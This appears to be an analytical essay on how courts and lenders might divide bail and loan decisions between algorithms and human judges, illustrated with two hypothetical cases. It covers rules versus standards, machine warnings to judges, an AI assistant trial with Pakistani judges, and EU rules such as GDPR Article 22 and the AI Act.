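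Whether to jail Daniel depends on another of Kim and colleagues' principles, respect for autonomy. It forbids acting on a plan that one must believe conflicts with somebody else's ethical plans, unless that person has consented. Jail would conflict with nearly all of Daniel's plans, including looking after his mother, so he goes home. But the principle also seems to require releasing a defendant with a 90% chance of disappearing. Kim and colleagues allow interference with unethical plans, but a court that has only a prediction doesn't know what the defendant is planning. They also accept implied consent, as when drivers agree to the rules of the road by driving, but this is hard to extend to people the police have arrested. A court that wanted to jail the second defendant would have to add an exception to the principle and defend it.

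Ruth's loan depends more on their third principle, which is to choose the option with the greatest total expected benefit among those that pass the other tests. The total includes her gains and losses as well as the lender's. Her estimated 6% risk of default is below the break-even point whether she would lose $12,000 or her home in a default, so she gets the full $20,000.

This design would be easy to run but hard to agree on, because somebody has to state the reasons behind every instruction and persuade a legislature or a lender to accept three contested principles. Kim and colleagues say that passing all three may not be enough to make an action right. The results also depend on how broadly one describes a plan. "I will miss court whenever my family needs me" might fail where Daniel's narrower plan passes.

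### Rules for common cases, standards for rare ones

A legislature that can't agree on moral principles can still compare the costs of rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, points out that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while standards usually cost more to apply, because people have to work out what a term like "reasonable" means in each case. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth its initial cost when the situation it covers arises often.

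Suppose a rule about excuses for missing court would cost $300,000 to research and debate, and $50 to apply in each case. A standard that excuses absences "for good reason" would cost $20,000 to write and $400 to apply. The rule costs $280,000 more up front but saves $350 a case, so it pays for itself after 800 cases. A large city might hear that many excuses in a year, while a county that hears 40 a year would need 20 years to recover the extra cost.

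The calculation should also include the harm from mistakes. If the rule wrongly jails one more defendant in every 50 than the standard would, and we value the harm of each mistake at $20,000, that adds $400 to the rule's cost per case. The rule then costs more per case than the standard, so it never pays for itself.

Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is settled before or after people act, which people often confuse. A rule can be detailed enough to ignore a missed date if the defendant has a hospital record for that day and came to court by the next working day. Under that rule, neither of Daniel's missed dates counts, and he goes home without anyone exercising mercy. He could also have read the rule while in hospital and known which papers to keep, whereas a test of "good reason" would have left him guessing. A defendant with an excuse nobody had foreseen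 would go before a judge.

Self-employed people often apply for loans, so by Kaplow's argument Ruth would face a rule, but the argument doesn't settle what the rule should be. A flat limit on debt payments of 40% of income would exclude her, because hers come to 44%. But a lender with thousands of such applicants could justify the work of writing a better rule, perhaps one that counts some of the income a new van would bring in.

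Computers may change these costs a good deal. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will set goals and machines will translate them into a vast catalogue of simple commands called micro-directives. Each person would get an instruction as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard. But someone still has to give the machine a goal. A command about Daniel would depend on how many missed court dates are worth one person's time in jail, a question lawmakers have usually avoided by writing "reasonable". With micro-directives, they would have to answer it or leave it to a programmer.

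### Codified and equitable justice

If machines make rules cheap enough, Kaplow's argument supports having rules for almost everything. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, see that as a danger. They distinguish *codified justice*, which favours standard treatment over discretion, from *equitable justice*, which relies on discretionary moral judgement in the individual case. Codified justice is older than AI. In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of their article gives the examples of the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to award disability benefits.

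They worry that AI will change what people want from courts. Its speed and apparent impartiality are easy to promote, while the benefits of discretion are hard to measure. Once a court has a machine that handles measurable facts well, the parts of the law that need moral judgement start to look like a nuisance. Under some murder laws, for example, courts must decide whether the killer had a "malignant heart". Lawmakers might drop that test because a machine can't apply it, without ever deciding that it was unimportant.

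Re and Solow-Niederman discuss four responses. Courts could experiment, programmers could try to build discretion into the software, people and machines could divide the work, or the government could shape the market for these tools. They think a greater role for government is the most promising single response, but would combine it with the others. The experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that programmers can build in discretion yet, because the models either applied the rule or ignored it, depending on the instruction.

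The division of labour affects Daniel most directly. A machine could check his charge and count his missed court dates, and a judge would decide whether the hospital visits matter. Fixed rules would decide most of Ruth's case, though the article is about public decisions and a private lender has weaker obligations to her than a public body would. She would get the formula's answer, perhaps with a right to complain.

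Jotwell compares this to football, where referees can use video. The video generally settles whether a goal has been scored. For a possible penalty or sending-off, the referee may watch it but still decides, because these calls involve fairness as well as fact. The comparison is useful, but the two can be hard to separate. Whether Daniel "missed" a court date seems like a question of fact, but he was there the next morning, so deciding whether to count it as missed also involves fairness.

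Another way to divide the work is by stage. Crootof, in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes proposals in which an AI system decides minor cases first and people can appeal to a human. This would suit Ruth, who can wait a week for her van, but it would suit Daniel badly because he might spend that week in jail.

Preserving equitable justice takes judges' time and keeps the prejudice and inconsistency that come with discretion. A badly drawn line between rules and judgement could combine the faults of both, with a slow, biased judge relying on a machine that has left out the facts that matter.

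### A warning for the judge

A court could leave the whole decision to the judge and use a machine only for occasional warnings. Morin-Martel (2023) proposes this for bail in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges’ trustworthiness*. His system would estimate risk and warn the judge only when the decision conflicted sharply with the estimate, like a car that warns a driver who is drifting out of the lane. It would warn a judge who was about to release a very high-risk defendant or jail a very low-risk one. He notes that without the second kind of warning, the system could only increase the number of people in jail.

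He wants a judge to stay in charge because defendants care about being heard. Research he cites found that people are much more willing to accept a decision against them if they think the process was fair. But he argues that a judge who uses the system deserves more trust than one who doesn't. People tend to give too little weight to statistics and too much to vivid details, such as a defendant who won't make eye contact. A judge who accepts help with this knows the limits of her competence, like an eye surgeon who refuses to operate without modern equipment.

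Suppose the system warns a judge who is about to release someone with more than a 50% risk of missing court, or to jail someone with less than a 10% risk. Daniel's risk is 40%, so neither warning appears. The judge asks where he was, hears about his mother and sends him home. If the release warning started at 35%, the judge would see it, but she would have information the system lacked. In Ruth's case, a similar system could warn a loan officer who was about to halve the loan of an applicant with a 6% risk.

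Morin-Martel admits that the comparison with driving is weaker than it looks. A driver who hears the warning can look at the road, but a judge has no quick way to check whether a defendant is dangerous, so she has to decide whether to trust the machine or herself. Morin-Martel would also use a more accurate model even if nobody could follow how it works, and he cites a survey in which 63.4% of people preferred such a model to a transparent but less accurate one. The survey is reasonable evidence about public trust, but a judge who changes her mind because of such a model's number still can't explain that number to the defendant.

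Setting the levels that trigger a warning is a moral judgement, as it is with any cut-off. Upturn's *Danger Ahead* criticises the frameworks that American courts already use to turn risk scores into decisions, because they contain crucial moral choices that don't get proper public scrutiny. It also warns of "zombie predictions", made by models trained on data from before recent bail reforms. If a reform has made people more likely to come to court, the old data will make new defendants look riskier than they are.

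Letting a human decide also means accepting the human's mistakes, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Dane County trial suggests that showing judges the algorithm's advice only in selected cases may not help much either.

AI tools may help more with the rest of a judge's work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT, based on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group got the assistant and training on how to use it, another got the assistant and only a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

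The tailored training quadrupled use of the tool. A district with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and this training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than it would have without them, an increase of 6.3% over the average district. Appeals fell slightly, and the written judgments were, if anything, better. Mehmood and colleagues estimate savings of about $38.50 for each dollar spent, and at least $10 on cautious assumptions.

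The results on speed are encouraging, but judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify the law and help with drafting, and it didn't estimate which defendants would return to court. Appeals are also a rough measure of quality, since a person may accept a bad decision because an appeal costs too much. Training is probably worth paying for in other courts that buy the software, because it moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

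### The copy as a check

Morin-Martel's system compares the judge's decision with a prediction of what the defendant will do. A court could instead compare it with the decision predicted by a model of her own past rulings. If the two differed, the system would prompt her to confirm her decision and give a reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's model of the surgeon works in a similar way, although they would correct it for bias first.

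The most modest use of mimicry is to model a judge's usual practice and flag her decisions that depart from it. This avoids some of the objections to other uses, because nobody has to claim that her usual practice is right. The system can't distinguish a lapse from an act of mercy, so it leaves the decision to the judge, who can. This approach also works where no outcome can show who was right, as in sentencing.

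Suppose a judge makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are lapses and 50 are deliberate exceptions. The copy flags 80% of each, along with 5% of the other 900 by mistake. She gets 125 flags, of which 40 are lapses, 40 are exceptions and 45 are false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about ten hours. That seems worthwhile to correct 40 mistakes, as long as she doesn't stop making exceptions to avoid the paperwork.

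Daniel's judge usually sets bail at $2,000 for two missed dates. If she asks why he missed them and releases him, the system flags the release. She types "in hospital with his mother, came to court the next morning both times", and he goes home. An appeal court or a later model can then use the reason she recorded. But Daniel most needs help if she is tired and sets bail at $2,000 without asking, and the system doesn't flag that decision because it is her usual one.

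Ruth does even worse. Her loan officer usually gives self-employed applicants half of what they ask for, so a machine that copies the officer's judgement won't flag an offer of $10,000. It will flag an offer of the full $20,000, and the officer will have to justify the better decision. Such a machine can catch departures from an officer's habits, but it also makes bad habits harder to correct.

The check should therefore help most with judges whose departures from the model are mostly noise, and least with the best judges, who did better than models of their own decisions. A court could run it alongside a prediction of outcomes. The model of the judge's decisions would catch her lapses and the outcome prediction would catch some of her bad habits, but she might ignore both if she had to respond to two sets of warnings.

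### Who decides each part

None of these proposals explicitly covers every part of a decision, so some table entries are inferences from the rest of the proposal.

| Part of the decision | Hybrid design | Rules and standards | Codified and equitable justice | Machine advises | Copy as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating facts | Data and surveys | Official applying the law | Machine | Machine and judge | Official |
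| Weighing the two kinds of error | Ethical principles | Lawmakers in common cases, judge in rare ones | Lawmakers, with discretion for the judge | Judge, though designers set the warning levels | Official |
| Barring factors | Ethical principles | Lawmakers | Lawmakers | Lawmakers and designers | Lawmakers |
| Making exceptions | Principles, if the excuse generalises | Lawmakers if common, judge if rare | Judge | Judge | Official, who must explain unusual ones |
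| Giving reasons | Stated principles and facts | Text of the rule, or the judge | Judge | Judge | Official |

None of the proposals in the table would let a copy of human judgement decide anything. Those that use data about people use it to estimate facts or to prompt an official to think again.

They disagree most about exceptions and about how to weigh the two kinds of error. The strongest consideration on exceptions is practical, since somebody has to ask Daniel where he was, and a written rule helps only if the people who wrote it thought of hospitals. A sensible court would write down the common excuses and let a judge hear the rest. But nothing Daniel tells the judge can settle how bad a missed court date is. If each judge decides that for herself, similar defendants get different treatment for no reason that concerns them. So how to weigh the errors seems to belong in a public rule,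 made by people voters can remove.

Estimating risk is the part of the decision that a machine can most safely take over, because a court can compare the estimates with what happened, as long as the court keeps releasing some people whose estimated risk is high.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union has written some of these divisions into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

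A lender in Germany that could show one of the exceptions applied could therefore use a machine to decide on Ruth's van loan, but she could ask for a person to review the decision. This resembles the proposal in which a machine decides first and people can appeal. Daniel's case would fall under a separate directive on criminal justice, which forbids purely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards that include the right to human intervention.

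The word "solely" leaves a way around Article 22, because a company can have a machine produce a score and a person sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

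The ruling matters for any system that only advises. Whether a human is really deciding depends on what the human does with the advice, and a signature is weak evidence of that. A loan officer is probably making the decision herself if she departs from the score when she has a reason, but probably not if she never departs from it. The ruling gives lenders no target rate for departures, though, so it is a standard, with the uncertainty Kaplow describes.

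The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness and those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool that advised on Daniel's bail would probably qualify. Developers must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep records. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and overrule it. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them in making the final decision. People affected by a loan or court decision that used a high-risk system's output will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role.

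These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and from 2 December 2027 for credit and courts. Until then, Ruth's European counterpart has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer law.

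The Act even exempts some checking systems that resemble the copy. A system in a high-risk field can be exempt from the duties if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's finished assessment without proper human review. The preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual pattern of marking. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour. A copy of Daniel's judge would have to process his record to predict her decision, so a court that wanted to use one should probably assume that the full duties apply.
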